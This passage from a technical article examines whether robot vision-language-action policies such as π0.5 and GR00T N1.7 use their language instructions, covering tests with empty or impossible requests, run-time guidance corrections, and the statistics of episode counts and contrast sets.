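The lifting rates show that the instruction affected which object the agent lifted. A policy that ignored the instruction would behave the same way under all five instructions and lift something in about 65% of episodes. If it lifted one object per episode, its rates for the two named objects would add up to at most about 65%, whereas the trained agent's rates add up to 101%.

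π0.5 redirected its grasp far more often here than in LIBERO-CF. The robots, objects and scoring all differ, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the training scenes, but these training scenes did require the model to tell several objects apart.

### Empty instructions and missing objects

The other three rows show that π0.5 used the words to choose an object but not to decide whether to grasp at all. Jang and colleagues studied this second decision in six LIBERO-Goal policies, using the same 200 starting states for every instruction. They counted a robot as not having started if it completed nothing, touched nothing and moved its arm less than 5 cm.

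With an empty instruction, all six policies started acting in all 200 episodes. Five completed some task in 30.5% to 94% of episodes. SmolVLA completed a task in only 2.5%, but it still acted instead of waiting, and touched the stove first in 198 of its 200 episodes. Each policy favoured one or two tasks, and these differed between policies even though the scenes were the same.

Impossible instructions made little difference. One version of GR00T N1.7 completed a task in 63.5% of episodes when the instruction named an absent object, and in 61% when it asked for an impossible action on a present object, such as eating the cream cheese. The official version completed a task in 73% of episodes with impossible actions.

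Jang and colleagues trace this to the demonstrations, which all begin with an instruction and end with a completed task. They fine-tuned GR00T N1.7 again, replacing 15% of the instructions with empty, neutral or random text and setting the target for those examples to no movement. In 1,800 episodes with such inputs, the new policies completed no task, although the arm often drifted by more than 5 cm. When the instruction named an absent object, they still completed a task in 66% to 70% of episodes. They had learned to recognize text that doesn't look like a request, but their training didn't require them to check whether the object was there.

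A generator could give the agent a reason to use the instruction by adding requests for absent objects, where the correct action is to stay still. These requests should use the same scenes as the feasible ones. Otherwise, the agent could learn which layouts require staying still and continue to ignore the instruction.

Tests with meaningless text also need care. When Jiang and colleagues replaced object names with random nouns, π0.5 still completed the original task in 97% of LIBERO-Object episodes. But the word list they used to find the names lacks "ketchup" and "milk", so some instructions still named their target. When they replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence, the rate was 65%.

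### What corrections at run time say about the data

Some methods make a finished policy follow its instruction more closely without retraining it. Fang and colleagues compute two movements at each step, one with the instruction and one without, and exaggerate the difference:

$$a_{\text{guided}}=a_{\text{without}}+\omega\,(a_{\text{with}}-a_{\text{without}}).$$

Setting $\omega=1$ gives the ordinary policy. The experiments with π0.5 used $\omega=1.5$. On LIBERO-CF, contact with the requested object rose from 30.8% to 40.5%, and success rose from 13.2% to 16.8%. When a separately trained policy without language supplied the second movement, contact rose to 46.3% and success to 21.7%.

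The correction can only amplify an effect that the instruction already has. The gain therefore shows that π0.5 had some ability to follow these requests, which its demonstrations had given it little reason to use. A few more demonstrations brought out more of it. In a test on a real robot, each scene had one common task with 20 demonstrations, and the team varied the number for the rare tasks. These are the combined successes on four rare tasks, with ten trials each:

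| Demonstrations per rare task | Ordinary policy | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Two demonstrations of each missing task did more than the correction did alone, and the combination worked best.

Amplifying the whole instruction also amplifies any location the policy has memorized for it. When Zhang and colleagues did this in scenes with moved targets, the gripper first closed on the alphabet soup in only 5 of 50 runs, down from 21, and the arm mostly went to the butter, which now stood in the soup's old place. Their own method strengthens the route through the image and suppresses the direct route from words to action. On LIBERO-Object with moved targets, it raised first closures on the target from 22% to 53% and success from 17% to 41%. It did not help with the barbecue sauce, whose name the model barely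 linked to the right part of the image. If such a correction works for an object, varied layouts may be enough to make the policy use what it already sees. Otherwise, the training data probably also have to teach the object's name.

### How many episodes a test needs

Suppose a scene has two candidate objects and the robot picks the right one in 60 of 100 episodes. A 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 50% to 69%, which barely excludes the 50% expected from guessing. But an exact binomial test gives a p-value of 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, so it doesn't exclude guessing.

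Even taken at face value, 60% is a weak result. If an agent follows its instruction in a share $f$ of episodes and otherwise picks at random among $n$ objects, its expected score is

$$f+\frac{1-f}{n}.$$

With two objects, a score of 60% means $f$ is only 20%. Such an agent is easier to distinguish from one that guesses when there are more candidates. The last column gives the number of episodes needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level.

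| Candidate objects | Score from guessing | Score if $f=20\%$ | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | About 195 |
| 3 | 33% | 47% | About 100 |
| 6 | 17% | 33% | About 45 |

These numbers are valid only if the episodes are independent. Runs of the same scene tend to have similar outcomes, so 100 episodes from five scenes, with 20 runs of each, can provide far less information than 100 episodes from different scenes. If the correlation between runs of the same scene is 0.3, the 100 episodes provide about as much information as 15 independent ones. LangGap's 260 episodes with a new destination come from 13 tasks, so they are better evidence about those tasks than about destinations in general. To account for correlation within tasks, Jang and colleagues compute their intervals by repeatedly resampling whole tasks, and then starting states within them.

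Contrast sets give more information from the same number of episodes. Suppose a tester uses 50 scenes with a mug and a bowl and asks for each object once in every scene, which again makes 100 episodes. The robot fetches the right object both times in 10 scenes and the same object both times in the other 40, so it is correct in 60 episodes, as before. If the instruction had no effect, the robot would be as likely to get both requests wrong as to get both right, so 10 scenes with both right and none with both wrong gives a p-value of 0.002. If the robot had instead got both right in 25 scenes, both wrong in 15, and fetched the same object twice in the other 10, it would still be correct in 60 episodes, but the p-value would be 0.15. The tester should therefore report how many scenes fall into each group as well as the average.

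### Testing with a different generator

Held-out scenes from the training generator still contain that generator's regularities. If the generator tends to put the target near the middle of the table, it will do so in the test scenes too, and an agent that relies on this will pass. Zhao and colleagues note that InstructMove has a related limitation because it fine-tunes and tests policies on the same task families, which makes it hard to distinguish general instruction following from adaptation to its templates.

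Their test on a real robot gives partial evidence on whether the trained agent follows its goal. They trained π0.5 on 2,000 generated demonstrations and placed at least five similar distractors around each target on a real table. The robot reached the right object in 28 of 50 trials, while guessing would give about 8. A policy trained on 200 real demonstrations succeeded in 19 trials, and one trained on both sets succeeded in 34.

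A second generator should use different object models and differ in how it places objects, selects distractors and words requests. The robot, cameras and table can stay the same, so a lower score is less likely to come from unfamiliar movements. The tester should also run scenes with a single object. If the agent handles those but fails with several objects, it probably relied on a cue that the second generator doesn't reproduce.

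The test scenes need the same audit as the training scenes. People who arrange scenes by hand have habits, such as putting the object they are about to request within easy reach, so they too should arrange each scene before drawing the request at random.
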